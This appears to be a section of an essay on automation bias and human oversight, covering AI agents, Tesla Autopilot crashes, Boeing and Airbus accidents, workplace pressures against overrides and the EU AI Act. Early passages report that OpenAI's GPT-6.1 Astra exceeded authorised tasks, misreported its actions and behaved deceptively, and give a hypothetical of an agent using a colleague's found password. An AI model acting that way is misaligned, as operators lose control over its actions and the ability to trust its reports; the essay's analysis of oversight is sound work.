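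Mitchell and colleagues also dispute the idea that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that authorising an agent's actions is more demanding than evaluating search results, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. In Anthropic's data, users do adapt, by approving more actions automatically and interrupting the agent more often. It is not known whether this helps them catch more of the agent's mistakes.

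### What an agent can do and what it may do

So far, an agent's limits have mostly meant things it does badly. But an agent can also do a task well while exceeding what the operator authorised. For example, an agent told to update a customer database might lack the password. A less capable agent might give up or update the wrong records. Another might find a colleague's password in an old file, log in and complete the update correctly. An operator who checked only the database would see nothing wrong.

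OpenAI met this second kind of limit in GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October 2026. On 28 September it said it had shelved the release (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Internal tests had found that the model tended to go beyond the tasks it was authorised to do without checking back, sometimes failed to report its actions accurately, and showed more of what OpenAI called deceptive behaviour than its predecessor.

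NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that the model had meanwhile become less prone to "model laziness", OpenAI's term for giving up when a task becomes hard. In Lee and See's terms, an operator could have had good reason to trust its performance but little reason to trust its purpose. A record of finished tasks would have raised trust in both, because it would not have shown how the model got past obstacles.

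OpenAI wanted agents to get better both at staying within their permitted scope and at pushing through obstacles, but these goals conflict. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, described the difficulty of achieving both. If an agent asks permission at every obstacle, approval fatigue returns.

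These accounts rest on OpenAI's description of its own tests and give no failure rates, so they can't establish how often an operator would have met the problem. They do indicate that going beyond the task is different from lacking ability. The UK AI Security Institute's tests of an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, support this distinction. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that in simulations without OpenAI's standard safeguards, the model sometimes reasoned that an action was out of scope and took it anyway.

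An operator therefore has to consider the two limits separately. Suppose an agent gets 5 per cent of its tasks wrong, losing 20 minutes each time, and exceeds its authority in 0.5 per cent, losing 1,000 minutes each time. An average of one minute per task is lost to errors and five to breaches, even though breaches are a tenth as common. After 100 tasks, the operator would probably have seen several errors, but there is a 61 per cent chance that no breach would have occurred.

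Poor work and breaches also have different remedies. Confidence scores and reviews of the result are aimed at poor work. To limit breaches, an operator can withhold passwords and permissions the task doesn't need, and require approval for the few actions that would do serious harm. To find breaches, the operator needs a log that the agent cannot edit, because the agent's own summary is useless if it misreports what the agent did.

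## Organisations, accidents and legal duties

An operator who has correctly worked out where a system fails may still have to follow it. In the UK, a faulty accounting system showed money missing from local post offices, and the Post Office prosecuted the sub-postmasters who ran them for embezzlement. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) counts 736 wrongful prosecutions and treats the case as automation bias among the system's users. But many of the sub-postmasters insisted that the figures were wrong. It was the managers and investigators above them who believed the software, and the sub-postmasters had no power to act on the fault they had found.

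### How a workplace can defeat a justified doubt

A workload target can limit overrides even when no rule forbids them. Suppose a clerk reviews the decisions of a fraud-detection program and has to finish 100 cases in a 420-minute day. Accepting a decision takes two minutes, while overriding one takes 15 because the clerk must write a justification. That leaves time for at most 16 overrides. A clerk who believes that 25 of the day's decisions are wrong must either miss the target or knowingly accept nine of them.

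People who are given authority may still lack the time to use it. According to The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, Amazon has reportedly required junior and mid-level engineers to get a more senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. This rule could cause the same shortage of reviewers that He and colleagues found.

Blame can have a similar effect. Let q be the chance, in the operator's view, that an output is wrong. Let A be the blame for accepting a wrong output and O the blame for overriding a right one. An operator who wants to minimise blame will override only when

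q > O / (O + A).

If mistaken overrides and mistaken acceptances bring equal blame, an operator who wants to minimise expected blame will override the program when more than 50 per cent sure that it is wrong. If a mistaken override brings four times as much blame, the threshold rises to 80 per cent, so an operator who is 70 per cent sure that the program is wrong will still follow it. Employers may create this imbalance unintentionally, for example by asking for a written reason for every override but not for acceptances.

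A tool's reputation among colleagues can also be better than its record. If 20 employees each find one serious error a year, correct it and tell nobody, they find 20 errors between them but each knows of only one. A newcomer who asks around will hear that the tool is reliable.

Kahn and colleagues compare two branches of the US military that ran similar missile-defence systems under different policies. The Army's 2002 guidance told crews to run its Patriot system in automatic mode by default, and critics said the training emphasised rote drills over judgement. In 2003, Patriot was involved in three friendly-fire incidents in Iraq. Two involved coalition aircraft that the system had misclassified, and three people died. In some of the incidents, a person had confirmed the decision to fire, but this final human check did not prevent the mistake.

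The Navy's policy for its AEGIS system favoured human judgement, and several sailors were involved in identifying each aircraft. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes nevertheless shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. AEGIS showed the aircraft climbing, but the crew, already fighting Iranian ships, reported that it was descending. The incidents were 15 years apart and involved different threats, so they can't show which policy was safer. They suggest that an organisation can teach its operators to doubt a system too little or too much.

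### Tesla's Autopilot: what drivers were told

Autopilot combines cruise control that adjusts to the traffic ahead with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. It is a "Level 2" system, which means the driver must watch the road throughout and be ready to take over. Tesla disclosed Autopilot's limits at length. The Model X manual contained more than 50 warnings about it, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020). Before using Autosteer, drivers also had to accept a message that described it as a "Beta" feature, with instructions to keep their hands on the wheel and advice against using it where lane markings were absent, faded or ambiguous.

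NHTSA argued in *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) that the name of Tesla's "Autopilot" suggests a car that drives itself, whereas competitors used words such as "assist" or "team". Drivers could switch Autopilot on wherever it detected lane markings, including on roads Tesla had not designed it for. In 2018, a driver following another car on a fast divided highway could go three minutes without touching the wheel before the first warning. The car judged attention by the turning force the driver's hands applied to the wheel, which doesn't show where the driver is looking.

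NHTSA's point about the name is a judgement rather than an experimental result. Its investigators did not compare drivers who had the same system under two different names, so the name's effect is hard to separate from that of the permissive controls.

### A driver who knew about the fault

On 23 March 2018 a 38-year-old software engineer was driving to work on Autopilot when his Model X steered out of its lane in Mountain View, California. It hit the end of a concrete barrier at about 71 mph, and he died in hospital. He already knew that Autopilot could fail at that spot. Four days earlier he had texted a friend that it "almost led me to hit the median again this morning". The NTSB reviewed 15 days of records from his commute and found two similar swerves. Both times his hands were on the wheel, and he steered back within two seconds.

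The driver neither steered nor braked before the crash. A game was active on his phone, and the NTSB concluded that it had probably distracted him. The car began to steer left about six seconds before the impact, then accelerated because it no longer detected a vehicle ahead. Earlier in the trip it had warned him to put his hands on the wheel, but it gave no warning in the last 15 minutes.

His belief about the limit was very specific, and he had acted on it at least twice. Another warning in the manual would have added nothing. A system might have saved him if it had detected that he had stopped watching the road, or if it had been designed not to steer where the markings were faded, as they were there.

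The NTSB had already recommended both kinds of safeguard after a fatal crash near Williston, Florida, in May 2016, when a Model S struck a truck's trailer. In *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), the board asked Tesla and other carmakers to restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for and to find better ways of sensing whether drivers were engaged. After another Model S on Autopilot hit a fire truck in California in January 2018, the NTSB again said that the design let drivers disengage too easily, according to Consumer Reports (2019).

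By 2020 the other five carmakers had responded to the recommendations, but Tesla had not done so officially. Tesla told the NTSB that limits on where a system may operate do not apply at Level 2, because the driver decides where to use it. That position has some appeal, since an attentive driver can see a junction coming and may benefit from steering help on an ordinary road. The NTSB answered that Tesla was counting on drivers to be attentive at all times, although research had long shown that people are poor at monitoring automation. It repeated its recommendations and asked NHTSA to help develop standards for driver monitoring and then make monitoring compulsory.

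### What regulators found later

NHTSA opened an inquiry in 2016 and closed it without identifying a defect trend, pointing to Tesla's hands-on-wheel monitoring and a new rule that locked out drivers who ignored repeated alerts. Its later investigation reached a different conclusion. It reviewed 956 crashes up to August 2023 that had initially appeared to involve Autopilot. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit something or someone in its path, and 14 people died in those crashes.

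For 109 of these frontal crashes, investigators could estimate how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard. The hazard would have been visible for at least five seconds in 59 crashes, including 19 in which it would have been visible for ten seconds or more. In 135 incidents with data on the driver's response, 82 per cent of drivers either did not brake or braked less than a second before impact. These drivers had satisfied Tesla's checks on engagement.

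Crash data alone cannot show how often Autopilot users miss hazards compared with other drivers. NHTSA also found that Tesla did not learn of every crash, which made the true crash rate uncertain. NHTSA based its case on how the crashes happened and on a comparison with other carmakers' systems. For example, Autosteer switched itself off when a driver steered by hand, which could discourage drivers from taking part in the driving. The other carmakers' systems that NHTSA tested paused and then resumed.

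NHTSA described the result as a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars and sent them a software update that made alerts more prominent and suspended drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. Kahn and colleagues note that drivers could easily ignore the accompanying instructions. In April 2024 NHTSA opened a further inquiry to examine the recall.

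Attention has since moved to Full Self-Driving (FSD), a more ambitious Tesla system that also requires constant supervision. *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech* (Ott, 2026) reports that by December 2025 NHTSA was looking into 62 complaints of traffic violations, such as running red lights. Tesla says in its defence that it has repeatedly told drivers the car cannot drive itself. Regulators reply that many drivers in these accidents reported no warning before the car behaved erratically.

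Another NHTSA investigation, upgraded in March 2026, covers about 3.2 million cars. The agency is examining whether FSD fails to detect when glare or dust impairs its cameras, and so fails to alert the driver in time. Infostart's *Bajban a Tesla önvezető álmai* (2026) reports that the agency had linked nine crashes to the problem, one of them fatal. A driver who got no warning would have to guess how well the cameras were working. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported further deaths, based on federal filings. The filings show only that carmakers reported a system as engaged, and redactions make it difficult for the public to learn more.

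### Airbus and Boeing

Airline pilots have far more training than drivers, but they too depend on what the manufacturer tells them and allows them to do. Kahn and colleagues contrast two design philosophies. Airbus sets "hard" limits, so the flight computers block commands that would damage the aircraft or cause a loss of control. Boeing sets "soft" limits, which warn pilots but let them override the limits. Airbus pilots therefore need to know when the protection is working, while Boeing pilots need to know what the automation is doing to overrule it.

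Two Boeing 737 Max 8 aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after new software called MCAS repeatedly pushed their noses down. Boeing had not adequately told pilots about MCAS. Kahn and colleagues see this as a departure from Boeing's own principle of designing for pilots' past training and experience. The pilots had the authority to stop MCAS but had to work out what was happening while alarms sounded.

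Kahn and colleagues also mention a near-crash involving "another" 737 Max 8, but Indonesia's accident report shows that it was the same aircraft that crashed the next day as Lion Air Flight 610. The earlier crew had stopped the nose-down movements by cutting power to the motor that adjusts the tail. Their entry in the maintenance log didn't mention this, or the stall warning that had shaken the controls, so the next crew never learned of the limit the earlier crew had discovered or how they had dealt with it.

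Air France Flight 447, an Airbus, crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009 after ice disrupted its speed measurements and the autopilot shut off. Kahn and colleagues blame a confusing flurry of alerts and pilots' dependence on automation. French investigators reported that losing the speed data also removed the hard limit that normally prevents a stall. The stall warning stopped when the measured speed fell very low and returned when the pilot lowered the nose, which was the correct action but seemed to trigger the warning.

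Both cases are better examples of designs that hid a change in what the system was doing than of crews simply trusting the automation too much. The 737 pilots fought the automation, and the Air France pilots had lost much of it. As on the Royal Majesty, the operators needed to know which mode the system was in.

### The moral crumple zone

Blame after an accident tends to fall on the person who was nominally in control. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position the "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that when an automated system fails as a whole, the human in it can end up bearing "the brunt of the moral and legal responsibilities", whether or not anyone planned it.

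The NTSB's findings on the Mountain View crash went well beyond driver error. The board named the driver's distraction and overreliance as causes, along with Autopilot's steering and its ineffective monitoring of the driver. It also found that he would most likely have survived if the crash cushion in front of the barrier had been working. Another car had crushed the cushion 11 days earlier, the highway patrol had failed to report the damage, and the state had not yet replaced it.

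An obvious objection is that people who bear no responsibility may take less care. The checking rule given earlier makes this precise. If an operator bears only a share s of the loss L from an uncaught error, a check is worthwhile for that operator when

p > c / (sdL).

In the earlier example of a one-minute check and a 20-minute loss, the threshold for checking rises from 5 to 20 per cent for an operator who bears a quarter of the loss. An operator who bears none of the loss has no selfish reason to check.

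By the same formula, if the operator can't catch the error, d is close to zero and no penalty makes checking worthwhile. The employer and the manufacturer largely determine c and d, through workload and design, and they have little reason to improve either if the operator bears the whole loss. Holding one party responsible also doesn't have to reduce another's responsibility. A court can hold a driver liable for playing a game at the wheel and the carmaker liable for a monitoring system that let the driver continue.

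A related question is whom clients hold responsible when a professional uses AI. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026), 157 people played students planning their courses with an adviser. In some versions the student picked an invalid course and the adviser missed it at first, but every session ended with a correct schedule. The table shows how willing participants were to use the adviser again, on a scale from 1 to 7.

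| How the session checked for errors | No error arose | The adviser missed an error at first |
|---|---|---|
| The adviser consulted a rule book | 6.36 | 4.39 |
| The adviser asked an AI to check | 6.10 | 4.89 |
| An AI monitored automatically | 5.93 | 5.32 |

People trusted the adviser less after the adviser missed an error, but they did not trust the AI measurably more after it caught the error. The loss of trust in the adviser looks smaller when an AI was involved, though the differences between the three kinds of session could be due to chance.

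This is only indirect evidence for a moral crumple zone, because the adviser had made a mistake and the AI was always right. A closer test would have the AI make the mistake and the adviser pass it on. The researchers also inferred responsibility from trust ratings instead of asking about it directly. In the error-free sessions, the student chose valid courses, so some of the loss of trust in the other sessions may have come from the problem with the student's choices rather than from the adviser's failure to notice it. Still, the result suggests that professionals may have a reason to avoid a tool that exposes their errors to clients, even if it also corrects those errors.

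### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, turns some of these concerns into legal duties for "high-risk" systems. It distinguishes providers, which develop systems or have them developed, from deployers, which use them in their work.

| Article | Who must act | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | Provider | Supply instructions that state the system's capabilities and limits, including its accuracy and the known circumstances that could affect it |
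| 14 | Provider | Design the system so that overseers can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard, override or stop it |
| 26 | Deployer | Assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them |

A 2026 amendment postponed these duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring or credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers. The Act leaves cars and aircraft largely to their own rules and exempts military systems, so these articles would not directly govern most of the systems described above.

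Operators may never read the information that Article 13 requires, a weakness it shares with other written disclosures. Article 26 comes closest to addressing the clerk's problem because it requires authority as well as competence, but it sets no maximum caseload. The "support" it requires could reasonably include enough time to check, though courts have not yet had to decide whether it does.

### Whether awareness can be tested

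Article 14 requires a design that enables overseers to remain aware of automation bias. A paragraph in the manual and a quiz may not meet this duty, because a quiz measures only what people know when they are thinking about the question. The Mountain View driver would have passed a quiz about that stretch of road, and the Volvo drivers had been told that their car would not avoid objects.

A better test would measure what overseers do. A provider could give two groups the same cases at a realistic pace, plant errors in known places, and give only one group the feature that is supposed to keep people alert. The provider would also have to count how often each group overrides correct outputs, in case the feature only made people more reluctant to accept any output.

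Testing a design this way is easier than testing one person. With 40 people and ten planted errors each, the group's detection rate could be estimated to within about 5 percentage points, or somewhat less precisely if people differ a lot. The test would measure the effects of awareness rather than awareness itself, since an overseer may be fully aware of automation bias and still accept a doubtful output because checking takes too much time or effort.

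A provider's laboratory also can't reproduce every deployer's targets and managers. The deployer would need to repeat the test in its own workplace and collect other evidence, such as how long a proper check takes compared with the time available. It could also record how often managers reverse an override that later proves correct. If managers usually reverse such overrides, the overseer has no authority in practice.

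Tesla measured force on the steering wheel to check that drivers were attentive, but some drivers who passed this check still crashed into hazards they had several seconds to see. Regulators may be tempted to accept evidence that is just as easy to collect, such as training certificates or a record that the overseer clicked on a warning, and this evidence could have the same weakness.
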